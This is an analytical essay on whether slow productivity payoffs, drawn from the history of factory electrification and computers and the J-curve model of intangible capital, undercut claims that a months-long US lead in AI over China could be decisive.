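# Do slow productivity payoffs rule out a quick, decisive AI advantage?

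## What is claimed about a short AI lead, and what is the argument from slow payoffs?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and American companies are ahead by some months. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about how much that lead matters. Some think the first country to build a powerful enough system could overpower every rival before the others caught up. Others make the argument from slow payoffs, which draws on economic history. Electric motors and computers raised productivity only after firms had spent years reorganizing around them (about forty years for factories adopting the motor). On this argument, a few months' head start in AI should not settle a contest between great powers.

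A lead here is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the AI capability the leader has now. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 vary. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, estimates two to three months, down from twelve to fourteen months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates "at least several months" in its policy paper *2028* (2026). The lead is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear what to measure. Stefan Bauschard points out in *The Race to What?* (2026) that one country can have the best model while the other has AI at work in more factories and hospitals.

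### How a few months could be decisive

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for its holder "to achieve complete world domination." A country could outproduce its rivals, or win a regional war, and still fall well short of that.

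The definition also covers what an actor could do, even if it never does it, which makes historical cases hard to judge. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) presented Bostrom's chapter on the subject to an online reading group, whose participants argued over the American atomic monopoly after 1945. One thought that early strikes on Soviet cities could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Graylin draws the skeptical lesson from the same case, since the monopoly lasted four years and the Soviet Union caught up.

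The strongest claim about short AI leads comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, could run billions of automated scientists and engineers. These could develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade, so a lead of only a short time in AI would become a large lead in military technology.

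Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a large technological lead does in war. He says the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage, and could even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors. Between nuclear powers, the whole argument depends on defeating deterrence, because a country cannot dominate a rival that can still retaliate.

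The claim about months is narrower because it assumes an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes very fast. In that case, Aschenbrenner writes, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive." A few months might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI well beyond it. The leader might not need to deploy its systems broadly to gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's examples are hacking that shuts down older militaries, limited drone swarms that threaten an opponent's leaders, and engineered bioweapons.

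The Gulf War gives this narrower claim little support. The coalition had bought its weapons and trained with them over many years, so the war is evidence of how much deployed technology is worth, but not of how fast an army can deploy it. Aschenbrenner concedes that "many frictions" could slow things down, but answers that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances. Ten years earlier, in Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already identified the important condition, which is very fast change in capability. He agreed that such change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without it, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

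### Who holds which view in 2026

Senior American politicians now talk as though everything depends on the AI race with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter," according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks expressed similar fears in June, according to Lucy Quaggin's *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026). In these remarks, they don't explain how a lead would turn into victory.

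Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes closer to explaining how a lead would matter. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He wants companies to slow down for safety without giving up the American lead. In a passage quoted by Bauschard, Amodei agrees with Bessent about the danger and adds that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies," for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that drones also need minerals, factories, trained units and supply lines, and that Amodei never explains how a better model overcomes a shortage of them.

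Anthropic's paper directly contradicts the argument from slow payoffs on one point. When a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the company expects the government that controls it to field that ability "in weeks, not years." Its best evidence is that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That payoff was fast, but it came at one organization, in work that, unlike fielding a drone fleet, consists entirely of code. The paper's other claims are more moderate. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, denies that the race has a finish line, and accepts that a country slightly behind could come out ahead by adopting AI faster. Anthropic also sells frontier models, and Graylin says that AI labs and their investors are the loudest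 believers in a decisive advantage and have a commercial interest in light regulation and public money.

Graylin rejects the belief itself, arguing that rivals copy AI advances quickly and that models are becoming cheap commodities, so the benefit goes to whoever puts them to use. Broderick McDonald and Mathew Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, also argue that deploying AI at scale matters far more than frontier innovation. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* makes the same argument in its advice to Washington, saying that the lasting advantage goes to countries that close the gap between invention and widespread adoption.

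AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* gives a different reason for doubt, which is that Chinese labs trail by only months, so a breakaway is unlikely. On its own, this argument assumes the point in dispute, that a lead of months is too short to bring dominance. Aschenbrenner claims that it might be long enough. To complete their case, the skeptics also need the argument that adoption is slow.

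Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that an AI lead should be measured in months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing capacity and sees this as its real advantage, because a country with more chips can run more AI workers even when its models are no better.

### The economic terms

The argument from slow payoffs uses terms from the economics of growth. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three criteria for a general-purpose technology: many sectors use it as an input, it has room to keep improving, and it makes research more productive in the sectors that use it. The computer chip meets all three. It is used in cash registers, cars and washing machines, it has grown cheaper and faster for decades, and it made inventions such as satellite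 navigation for drivers practical. The list in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system alongside steam engines and electricity, so a way of organizing work can also qualify.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from its invention. For example, contactless payment cards existed for years before most shops had readers for them.

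Complementary investments are the things an adopter must add before a technology pays off, such as new processes, skills, data, buildings or, for an army, doctrine. A home charger for an electric car is one example. Some of these investments become intangible capital, which means lasting productive assets without physical form. A bakery's tested recipes and staff routines may be worth as much as its oven, but official accounts record the oven and omit much of the rest.

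Labor productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that gets 200 loaves from ten hours of work has a labor productivity of 20 loaves an hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labor and capital combined. A common formula is

TFP = output ÷ (capital^(1/3) × labor^(2/3)),

where the exponents reflect the rough shares of income that go to capital and labor. Suppose the bakery doubles its capital by adding a second set of equipment, and the same ten hours now yield 252 loaves. Labor productivity has risen by 26 percent. TFP has not moved, because doubling the capital accounts for the entire gain (2^(1/3) is about 1.26). If the staff had instead reached 252 loaves with the old equipment, by arranging their work better, both measures would have risen by 26 percent.

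### The argument in five premises

Laid out step by step, the argument from slow payoffs runs as follows.

1. Most of AI's value depends on complementary investment.
2. That investment takes years.
3. Rivals match the leader's AI capability within months.
4. No narrow channel gives the leader a decisive result first. A narrow channel is a use of AI that can yield a strategic payoff through one or a few organizations, without wide adoption.
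5. Early gains do not compound.

Therefore a lead of a few months cannot be decisive.

If all five premises hold, the follower acquires the capability while the leader is still retraining staff and rebuilding processes, and the two then go through the slow work of adoption at almost the same time. Those who regard AI as a "normal technology," which spreads at the speed of institutions, rely mainly on the first two premises. The first identifies the source of the delay. If it were false, there would be little delay, which is an extreme case of the second being false. Any one of the other four can defeat the conclusion on its own if it is false.

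A six-month lead matters more when the delay before payoffs is shorter, because it covers a twentieth of a ten-year rollout but half of a one-year rollout. Cutting the delay from ten years to seven would change little, but if it fell to a few months, perhaps because AI systems did much of the reorganizing themselves, the leader would be able to collect most of the benefit before the follower had begun.

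The third premise could fail if the lead grows. If the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research, a six-month lead could become several years, and even a slow rollout would be well advanced by the time the rival caught up. Aschenbrenner's scenario does not require the lead to grow. The rival could stay six months behind while each month brings far more progress than before. In that case the third premise holds, and the argument depends on the fourth.

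The fourth premise is the most vulnerable, because a single exception would refute it. The first premise is about *most* of AI's value, and productivity figures are averages over a whole economy. A method for disabling an enemy's command networks could decide a war while barely affecting either. So even good evidence that productivity rises slowly cannot establish the fourth premise. One participant in Grace's reading group made the related point that a project would not need to control half the world economy if it could control the armies. Graylin answers that the advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless the leader is willing to launch an all-out preemptive strike with an untested system, and that even a successful strike would bring devastating retaliation. A narrow capability would therefore be decisive only if it were powerful enough to prevent that retaliation and a government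 dared to use it in the short time available.

Compounding could undermine the conclusion even if everything else about AI is slow. The leader could spend its first modest profits on more chips, use them to build better AI, and earn larger profits from that AI. Anthropic expects a similar loop, in which an advantage in computing power produces better algorithms and then a durable lead. The gap widens only if the loop runs faster than the follower can copy, and copying is usually cheaper than inventing.

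Smaller failures of the premises can also add up. A two-year delay and a one-year lead would each look like a modest correction to the second and third premises, but together they would put the leader halfway through its rollout before the follower started.

### Decisive at once, or decisive eventually

Calling an AI lead "decisive" can mean two things. It can mean that the leader can immediately defeat or disarm its rivals, during the months in which they lack the capability. It can also mean that the lead eventually becomes decisive because it starts a divergence that the follower can never reverse, even after matching the original breakthrough. A shorter delay before payoffs, a longer lead or a narrow channel could make the first claim true, while compounding supports the second.

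Aschenbrenner makes both claims. The hacking and the drone swarms belong to the first, and his forecast that the leaders' GDP would far outstrip that of the countries behind them "within at most a decade" belongs to the second. He conflates the two when he warns that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. Skeptics can make the reverse mistake when they show that a sudden victory is unlikely and conclude that the lead hardly matters.

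The think tank RAND has examined the second claim separately. Its paper *Decisive Economic Advantage* models when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting limit on a rival's ability to compete. In its simulations, the median time to lasting economic dominance is about 10 years when an intelligence explosion drives it, though some runs take only three, and about 14.5 years when the leader simply accumulates gains. These are outputs of a stylized model, not forecasts, but they change what the history of slow technologies can prove. If firms need ten years to reorganize around AI, a victory within six months is much less likely, unless a narrow channel exists, but dominance that takes ten or fifteen years to build leaves time for the reorganization.

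## Why did electric motors take forty years to raise factory productivity?

The best-known evidence that complementary investment takes years comes from American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is a generator). He thought computers might be following the same path, which would explain why they had not yet raised productivity. A later essay, "The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT", reports that around 1900 only 3 percent of homes used electric lighting, and motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines.

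### From overhead shafts to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change inside the factory from what engineers and manufacturers wrote at the time. In a typical steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these "line shafts" to shorter shafts and then down to the machines. Other belts drove the next floor through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fires spread.

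Under this system, machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. All the shafting turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. Friction consumed between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, which gave owners a good reason to pack the machines close to the engine. Work stopped in a whole room when a shaft broke, and throughout the factory when the engine broke.

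The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept nearly everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the weaving floor worked as before.

Group drive, which spread from the 1890s, went further by dividing the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting in some 40 separate shops. Managers could switch off an idle shop, and a broken shaft stopped one group of machines instead of the whole plant. Buildings began to change too. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a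 shape that would have been very awkward to serve with belts from a central shaft. But the machines in each group still had to line up with a shaft.

Unit drive put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. Roofs and walls no longer had to support heavy rotating machinery, so builders could make them lighter. Wires could carry power to any part of a building, so a factory could spread out on one floor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect the single-story factory with this stage in particular. Managers could place machines in the order in which materials passed through them, so workers no longer had to haul half-finished goods back and forth. Overhead cranes could travel through space that belts had once filled. Mechanics could repair or move one machine while the rest kept running. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40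 more presses into the same building after it switched.

Saving energy was a minor benefit. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so total costs fell by less than 1 percent. Higher output was a much larger benefit. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker's informants were enthusiasts at engineering meetings and probably overstated the gains. Still, the reports show that engineers understood the main benefit almost twenty years before it appeared in national figures, so ignorance cannot explain most of the delay.

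### The surge of the 1920s

By Devine's figures, electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. But David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

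The economist John Kendrick's indexes, which Devine reprints, show how abrupt the change was. From 1909 to 1919, factories used 25 percent more hours of labor and 71 percent more capital to produce 41 percent more output. Over the next ten years they produced 64 percent more output with 5 percent fewer hours and only 8 percent more capital. Putting the second set of figures into the TFP formula given earlier yields

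TFP in 1929 ÷ TFP in 1919 = 1.64 ÷ (1.08^(1/3) × 0.95^(2/3)) ≈ 1.65,

a rise of 65 percent, or about 5 percent a year. The same calculation for the previous decade gives a rise of about 1 percent in total. Kendrick's own estimate for the 1920s is higher still, at 76 percent for manufacturing. For the whole private economy it is 22 percent, and for farms, few of which had electricity, 14 percent.

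The surge was also broad. Of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, 13 had faster productivity growth in 1919–29 than in 1909–19. The exception was transportation equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the earlier decade. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises everywhere at once, like yeast, and growth that appears in scattered places, like mushrooms. Growth in the 1920s looked like yeast, which suggests a common cause.

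Breadth alone cannot identify that cause, since a boom or a change in the labor market would also affect every industry. The figures for capital are more specific evidence for electricity. Capital needed per unit of output rose in all 17 industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but fell in 15 of them in the 1920s. Capital productivity improved more in the industries that electrified more. We would expect this effect from unit drive, because it removed the need for shafts and heavy buildings and let the same plant produce more goods.

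### Why factories waited

David and Wright blame the slow pace before the 1920s largely on old factories that still worked. An owner deciding whether to rebuild had to compare the full cost of a new electric plant with only the running costs of the old one, because the old building and engine were already paid for. A clearly better plant could therefore not be worth building for another twenty years. Many owners instead added motors to their existing equipment, which limited what the motors could do. In the strong investment climate of the 1920s, many firms finally had a reason to build from scratch.

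Electricity was also expensive or unavailable. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Large regional power stations could make it more cheaply, especially with the new steam turbines, but they needed many customers over a wide area, and local politics hindered such networks. Holding companies could raise the money to build and run regional systems only once state regulation of utilities had largely replaced regulation by towns and cities. Utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17, and by 1919 factories bought the electricity for 57 percent of their motor capacity.

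Unit drive also needed much more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much in total. A motor driving a group of machines could be sized for their average load, because they rarely all worked hard at once, but a motor driving a single machine had to handle that machine's peak load. Machine makers also had to redesign products they had built for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their models for individual motors, and in 1928 a textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer was recommending group drive for many uses, so a factory that kept its shafts was not necessarily badly managed.

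Economists long had to infer these causes from industry totals, because the government had destroyed the original census returns for individual factories. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, instead used the annual reports that North Carolina's labor department published on the state's manufacturers. They cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent.

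The mills' choices fit well with the explanation that old plants slowed the switch to electricity. New mills chose electricity much sooner than existing ones, and after 1915 the great majority of new mills did. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 didn't use it. Three of those had bought an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Mills with water wheels, which cost little to run, switched less readily than mills with steam engines. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, as were factories with more capital.

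Damron also found that mills running entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills with none. For mills that combined electricity with steam or water, the difference was about 1 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison is only suggestive, because the all-electric mills may have been newer or better run to begin with. Still, we would expect this pattern if most of the benefit came from rearranging the factory.

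### How much of the surge was electricity?

Discussions of AI often simplify this history. In the RAND paper *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, Sytsma (2025) explains the delay by factory redesign alone. In this account, early adopters swapped one engine for another, and productivity growth rose only when factories changed their layouts. Sytsma suggests that AI could follow a similar pattern.

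David and Wright consider redesign important, but they insist that technology alone is not an adequate explanation. They also credit a largely independent force, the end of mass immigration from Europe. More than a million Europeans a year had been arriving in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this immigration, and Congress then closed it off by law. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer.

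The two forces reinforced each other. Expensive labor gave factories more reason to stop paying people to carry things around, which took over 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill by one estimate that Damron cites. The new plants also needed reliable and experienced workers, because when materials flow continuously, one person's mistake can hold up everyone else. Henry Ford's assembly methods spread in the same decade, helped by his willingness to publicize them, and they too worked better with wires than with shafts. It is hard to say how much each change would have achieved alone.

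Studies cited by Damron, including David's 1990 article, attribute between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing TFP from 1919 to 1929 to electrification, which leaves at least half to other causes. Damron also found that when a cotton mill electrified, its labor productivity rose by about 10 percent and its TFP by about 9 percent, relative to mills that did not. Those are large gains for one investment, but they are small next to a 76 percent rise in a decade, and many factories already had motors when that decade began.

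Cotton mills may not be typical. In a smaller sample of established factories in other industries, electrification was associated with a rise of about 25 percent in output per worker. These comparisons also miss benefits that reached every factory, such as cheaper or better machines from electrified suppliers. Even so, the surge was probably not entirely a delayed effect of electrification. Some of it came from events of the 1910s and 1920s that installing motors sooner would not have brought forward. The date of the surge therefore partly reflects those events, not just how long electrification took to raise productivity.

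### Gains came sooner where power was cheap

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct challenge to the view that electricity raised productivity slowly. It examines whether factories that got cheap electricity early became more productive quickly. In practice, these were factories near hydroelectric plants, because sending power over long distances was costly or impossible.

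The study compares industries within the same county, because places with fast rivers may have had other advantages over places without them. Some industries, such as flour milling and ice making, used a lot of mechanical power before electrification, and others used little. If cheap electricity raised productivity, it should have raised it more in the industries that used a lot of power, and this difference should have been larger in counties within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant than in counties farther away. This method controls for both the national trend of each industry and the general advantages of each county.

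By 1900, being near hydropower had given an energy-intensive industry about 4 percent more labor productivity growth than a less energy-intensive one. The difference grew to about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no such difference in 1880, before factories had electric power, so it is less likely that the counties near hydropower were already on a different path.

Factories near cheap power also changed how they worked. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, the energy-intensive industries there used more capital per worker, employed relatively fewer craftsmen and more production workers, and had a wider range of occupations. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was the price or absence of power, and that the need to reorganize mattered less than economists had thought. They can also explain why earlier researchers saw a long lag. When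 they ignore location and compare only industries across the country, the gains in their data do not show up until 1930, because the national average hides the fast gains in a few well-placed counties.

This is strong evidence against a fixed delay of forty years, but it does not show that reorganization was quick or unimportant. The study has figures on electricity use by county and industry only for 1920, so it infers the earlier effects from location. It measures labor productivity, not TFP, so part of the gain may reflect extra capital per worker. A change in the mix of occupations also does not establish that factories changed their floor plans. Unit drive was rare in 1900, so the early gains must have come mostly from cheaper power and the first, partial rearrangements. The advantage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1920, so even the best-placed industries waited up to two more decades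 for most of it.

Damron's mills help reconcile the two accounts. Access to power largely determined when a factory could start using electric motors, and its old building and shafts limited how much it gained. The national delay was long because many factories had to wait both for the power network to reach them and for their old plant to reach the end of its useful life, and these waits began at different times in different places.

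### What the electric timetable can predict

David and Wright did not present forty years as a general rule. They noticed that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric power had in factories around 1900, but they warned readers not to extrapolate from the resemblance, writing that "a cautious, even skeptical attitude is warranted." The pace depends on business decisions and public policies that nobody has made yet. *Computer And Dynamo* (David 1989), an earlier and longer treatment of the analogy, had stressed that such transitions depend on chance and on the path already taken. The timetable for electrification also varied by country, since Britain started later than the United States and then moved faster.

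How much the electric case supports the argument from slow payoffs depends on which causes of delay carry over to AI. Businesses can already use AI systems over the internet, so they do not have to wait for a new network to reach their town. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that missing power caused most of the delay, the electric case gives less reason to expect a long delay for AI. However, Sytsma warns that slow construction of power plants and transmission lines may still hold AI up. The delay from keeping old assets that still work probably carries over better, although a company's old software and routines may be easier or harder to replace than a brick mill.

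None of the evidence from electrification shows an industry-wide payoff within months. The fastest gains that Fiszbein and colleagues report appear between consecutive censuses ten years apart, so their data cannot show whether a change took two years or nine. Someone who doubts that a short AI lead would be decisive can accept their findings, drop the claim of a forty-year lag, and still argue that a lag of several years is long compared with a six-month lead.

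## Why were computers missing from the productivity figures, and what does the J-curve explain?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David compared computers with electric motors to try to explain this puzzle, which economists call the Solow paradox.

According to *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998), American TFP grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by only 0.2 percent a year afterward. Growth in labor productivity fell from 2.9 to 1.1 percent. Businesses were buying more and more computers during this slump, and many people expected the machines to end it. The economist Zvi Griliches objected that the slump was a separate problem that might have nothing to do with computers. Even if he was right, it is odd that so much investment had so little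 visible effect on the productivity figures.

### Rival explanations

One explanation is that computers were still too small a part of the economy to add much to growth. In standard growth accounting, an input adds to growth in proportion to its share of total income. If computers account for 1 percent of income and their quantity grows by 20 percent a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Economists found roughly that contribution for the 1980s. Computers made up 2 percent or less of physical capital, partly because companies replaced them so quickly. Assuming that they earned unusually high returns raised the estimate only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

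This explains slow growth in output, but Triplett thinks Solow must have meant TFP. TFP already accounts for computers as capital, so replacing clerks with cheap computers does not by itself raise it. The economist Dale Jorgenson emphasized that companies were mostly substituting computers for other things because they had become so cheap. If so, there was little reason to expect a jump in those companies' TFP.

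Mismeasurement is another possible explanation. Banks and insurers used computers heavily, and it is hard even to define what a bank produces. Triplett also describes a toy company that once made its toys in the United States. Computers and cheap communications let it design and market toys from an American head office while Asian factories make them and a Caribbean bank handles the payments. The company becomes much more profitable, but nobody knows how to measure the output of a head office. Triplett guesses that errors like these hid some of the gains but were too small to resolve the paradox. They also fit the timing badly, since the slump began abruptly in 1973 and measurement would have worsened gradually.

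David's explanation was that the productivity gains were delayed. David and Wright report that computers supplied about half a percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and nearly 14 percent in 1990, so most of the spread was very recent when Solow wrote. They also explain why early personal computers changed so little. In the 1970s, companies began buying machines designed for one job, such as producing contracts and insurance forms. General-purpose personal computers replaced these in the mid-1980s because they were more flexible and easier to upgrade. Office workers used them to make better-looking documents and new kinds of reports, but the company's main records stayed on its mainframe, and many personal computers served as little more than terminals for it. David and Wright compare this to group drive, in which factories added motors but kept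 the shafts.

Triplett doubts that the comparison with electricity is useful, because the prices behaved differently. Computing power fell in price by a factor of more than 2,000 in about 45 years, whereas by David's account electricity did not start getting cheaper until its fourth decade. Old water mills therefore competed with electric power for a long time, while computers quickly replaced mechanical calculators. Triplett infers that companies computerized their most valuable tasks first and less valuable ones as prices fell. As a graduate student he had to wait to use a computer, but by 1998 the one on his desk sat idle until he needed it. If he is right, the best gains from computers may already have arrived, and waiting longer would not bring a surge.

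Some people thought computers were overrated. Triplett cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies abandoned 42 percent of their information-technology projects before completion, and a failed project at the tax authority that cost more than $3 billion. Each new version of a program also forced users to unlearn old commands. But people rarely kept the old versions for long, and it would be strange if nearly all of them were wrong to upgrade. Triplett adds that past waste has no clear implication for the future. Companies might do much better once they learned to use their computers, or they might already have bought too many.

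### What happened inside companies

National figures could not settle this dispute, because they average together companies that used computers well and companies that used them badly. In the 1990s Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and others turned to data on individual companies. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) compares changes in computer use with changes in productivity at 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. Computers earned about the normal return on an investment when the changes were measured over a single year, but their contribution was up to five times greater when the changes were measured over five to seven years.

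Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the return grew because companies spent those years changing how they worked. Errors in recorded computer spending could produce part of this pattern, since they obscure a one-year change more than a seven-year change. Still, Brynjolfsson and Hitt's explanation fits what researchers saw when they visited companies.

One of these was a large maker of medical products, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) call "MacroMed" in *Beyond Computation*. It bought computer-controlled machines to offer a wider variety of products, stopped paying workers by the piece, and let them schedule the machines themselves. At first the results were disappointing. One well-meaning worker explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping a machine to switch products, which had been good advice for the old equipment. The new machines were so flexible that the workers managed to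 run them much like the old ones. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with handpicked young employees who didn't know the old habits. Productivity there rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from seeing how the work was done.

Other systems paid off sooner. Baxter, a hospital supplier, spent about $30 million on a system that let hospitals order electronically. The system saved $10 million to $15 million a year and cost about $3 million a year to run, so Baxter could recover its money in roughly two and a half to four years. Baxter originally wanted only to replace handwritten purchase orders. It later used the data to take over managing hospital stockrooms, and its managers believed the resulting extra sales were worth more than the savings.

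Larger samples also suggest that computers and reorganization work best together. In a survey of about 400 large companies, those in the top half for both computer investment and decentralized decision-making were about 5 percent more productive than those in the top half for only one. The direction of cause is less certain, because another study cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that factories with advanced technology had often been more productive before they installed it. Good managers may both buy more computers and run more productive companies.

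Even with that doubt, the company data are hard to reconcile with the view that computers were useless. The data cover 1987 to 1994, when the national figures still looked poor. They also suggest a different delay from the forty years in the electric case. Computers roughly covered their cost within a year, and the larger gains took at least five to seven years.

### The surge of 1995–2004

The national figures then improved. By the estimates Brynjolfsson and Hitt collect, computers added about 0.3 percentage points a year to output growth in the 1970s and 1980s, and 1.0 or 1.1 in the second half of the 1990s. TFP growth averaged 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. This looked like the delayed payoff that David had suggested was possible.

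But part of the surge came from making computers rather than using them. In 1997 Americans spent about 1.4 percent of GDP on computer hardware, and quality-adjusted prices were falling by about 25 percent a year. Spending the same share of GDP each year therefore bought enough extra computing to add about 0.35 percentage points to growth (1.4 × 0.25), regardless of how buyers used it. The economist Robert Gordon argued that productivity had risen enormously in the industries that made computers, with little sign of an extra gain in those that used them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt reply that this split depends on how statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, because a different price index would attribute some of the makers' gain to the users.

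The surge then ended, and measured American TFP growth averaged only 0.40 percent a year from 2005 to 2017. Syverson (2022) reports in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk based on a joint paper of the same title, that labor productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. If the American surge came from reorganizing around computers, that payoff lasted about a decade. Economists now had a second paradox to explain, because machine learning was improving rapidly while productivity growth was slow again.

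### The J-curve model

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) start by noting that official accounts omit intangible capital. Statisticians count a new machine as part of the economy's output, but they treat the wages of employees who redesign their work around the machine as a cost.

The standard calculation of TFP begins with

Y = A × F(K, L),

where Y is measured output, K is measured capital, L is labor and A is TFP. The function F combines the two inputs, as the bakery formula in the first section does. Write g(X) for the growth rate of X, and s(X) for the payments to input X as a share of measured output. TFP growth is what remains after subtracting the growth that the inputs account for:

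g(A) = g(Y) − s(K)g(K) − s(L)g(L).

This remainder is often called the Solow residual, after the same Robert Solow. It goes wrong when companies produce and use intangible capital that nobody counts. True output, T, is then

T = Y + φI = B × G(K, U, L).

Here I is the amount of new intangible capital that companies create in a year, and φ is its price, so φI is the value of the unmeasured investment. U is the stock of intangibles built up in earlier years. B is true TFP, and G combines all three inputs. Intangibles appear on both sides of the equation because companies produce them as an output and later use them as an input to produce other things.

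Let η be the share of true output that goes into unmeasured intangibles, so that η = φI ÷ T and Y = (1 − η)T. With some rearranging, the error in measured TFP growth is

g(A) − g(B) = g(1 − η) − η[s(K)g(K) + s(L)g(L)] + (1 − η)s(U)g(U).

The term g(1 − η) is the growth in the fraction of output that statisticians count. It is negative while companies are shifting effort into intangibles. The term in square brackets is the growth due to extra machines and workers, and it has a minus sign because some of them produce intangibles that never appear in Y. Both terms usually make productivity growth look too low. The last term is the growth in measured output that comes from having more intangible capital. It usually makes productivity growth look too high, because statisticians don't know this input exists and credit its contribution to TFP.

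When a technology is new, companies are creating intangibles but have accumulated few of them. The uncounted output then exceeds what the uncounted input contributes, so measured growth is too low. Later, companies have accumulated enough intangibles to contribute a lot to production, and measured growth is too high. A graph of the error over time dips below zero and then climbs above it, somewhat like the letter J. As the investment matures, the errors from leaving out the output and the input come closer to canceling out.

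### A worked example

Suppose that labor and measured capital stay constant, so the term in square brackets is zero. In one year, true output rises from 100 to 102, and the share of it going into intangibles rises from 0 to 2 percent. The new intangibles are worth 2.04, so measured output is 99.96. Since inputs didn't change, true TFP grew by 2 percent, but measured TFP growth is about zero.

Some years later, the share going into intangibles has stopped rising. Measured output now grows at the same rate as true output, say 2.5 percent a year. Intangibles earn 5 percent of true output and their stock grows 10 percent a year, so they contribute 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points of that growth. True TFP growth is therefore 2 percent. Statisticians see no increase in any input, so they record all 2.5 percent as TFP growth, overstating it by 0.5 points.

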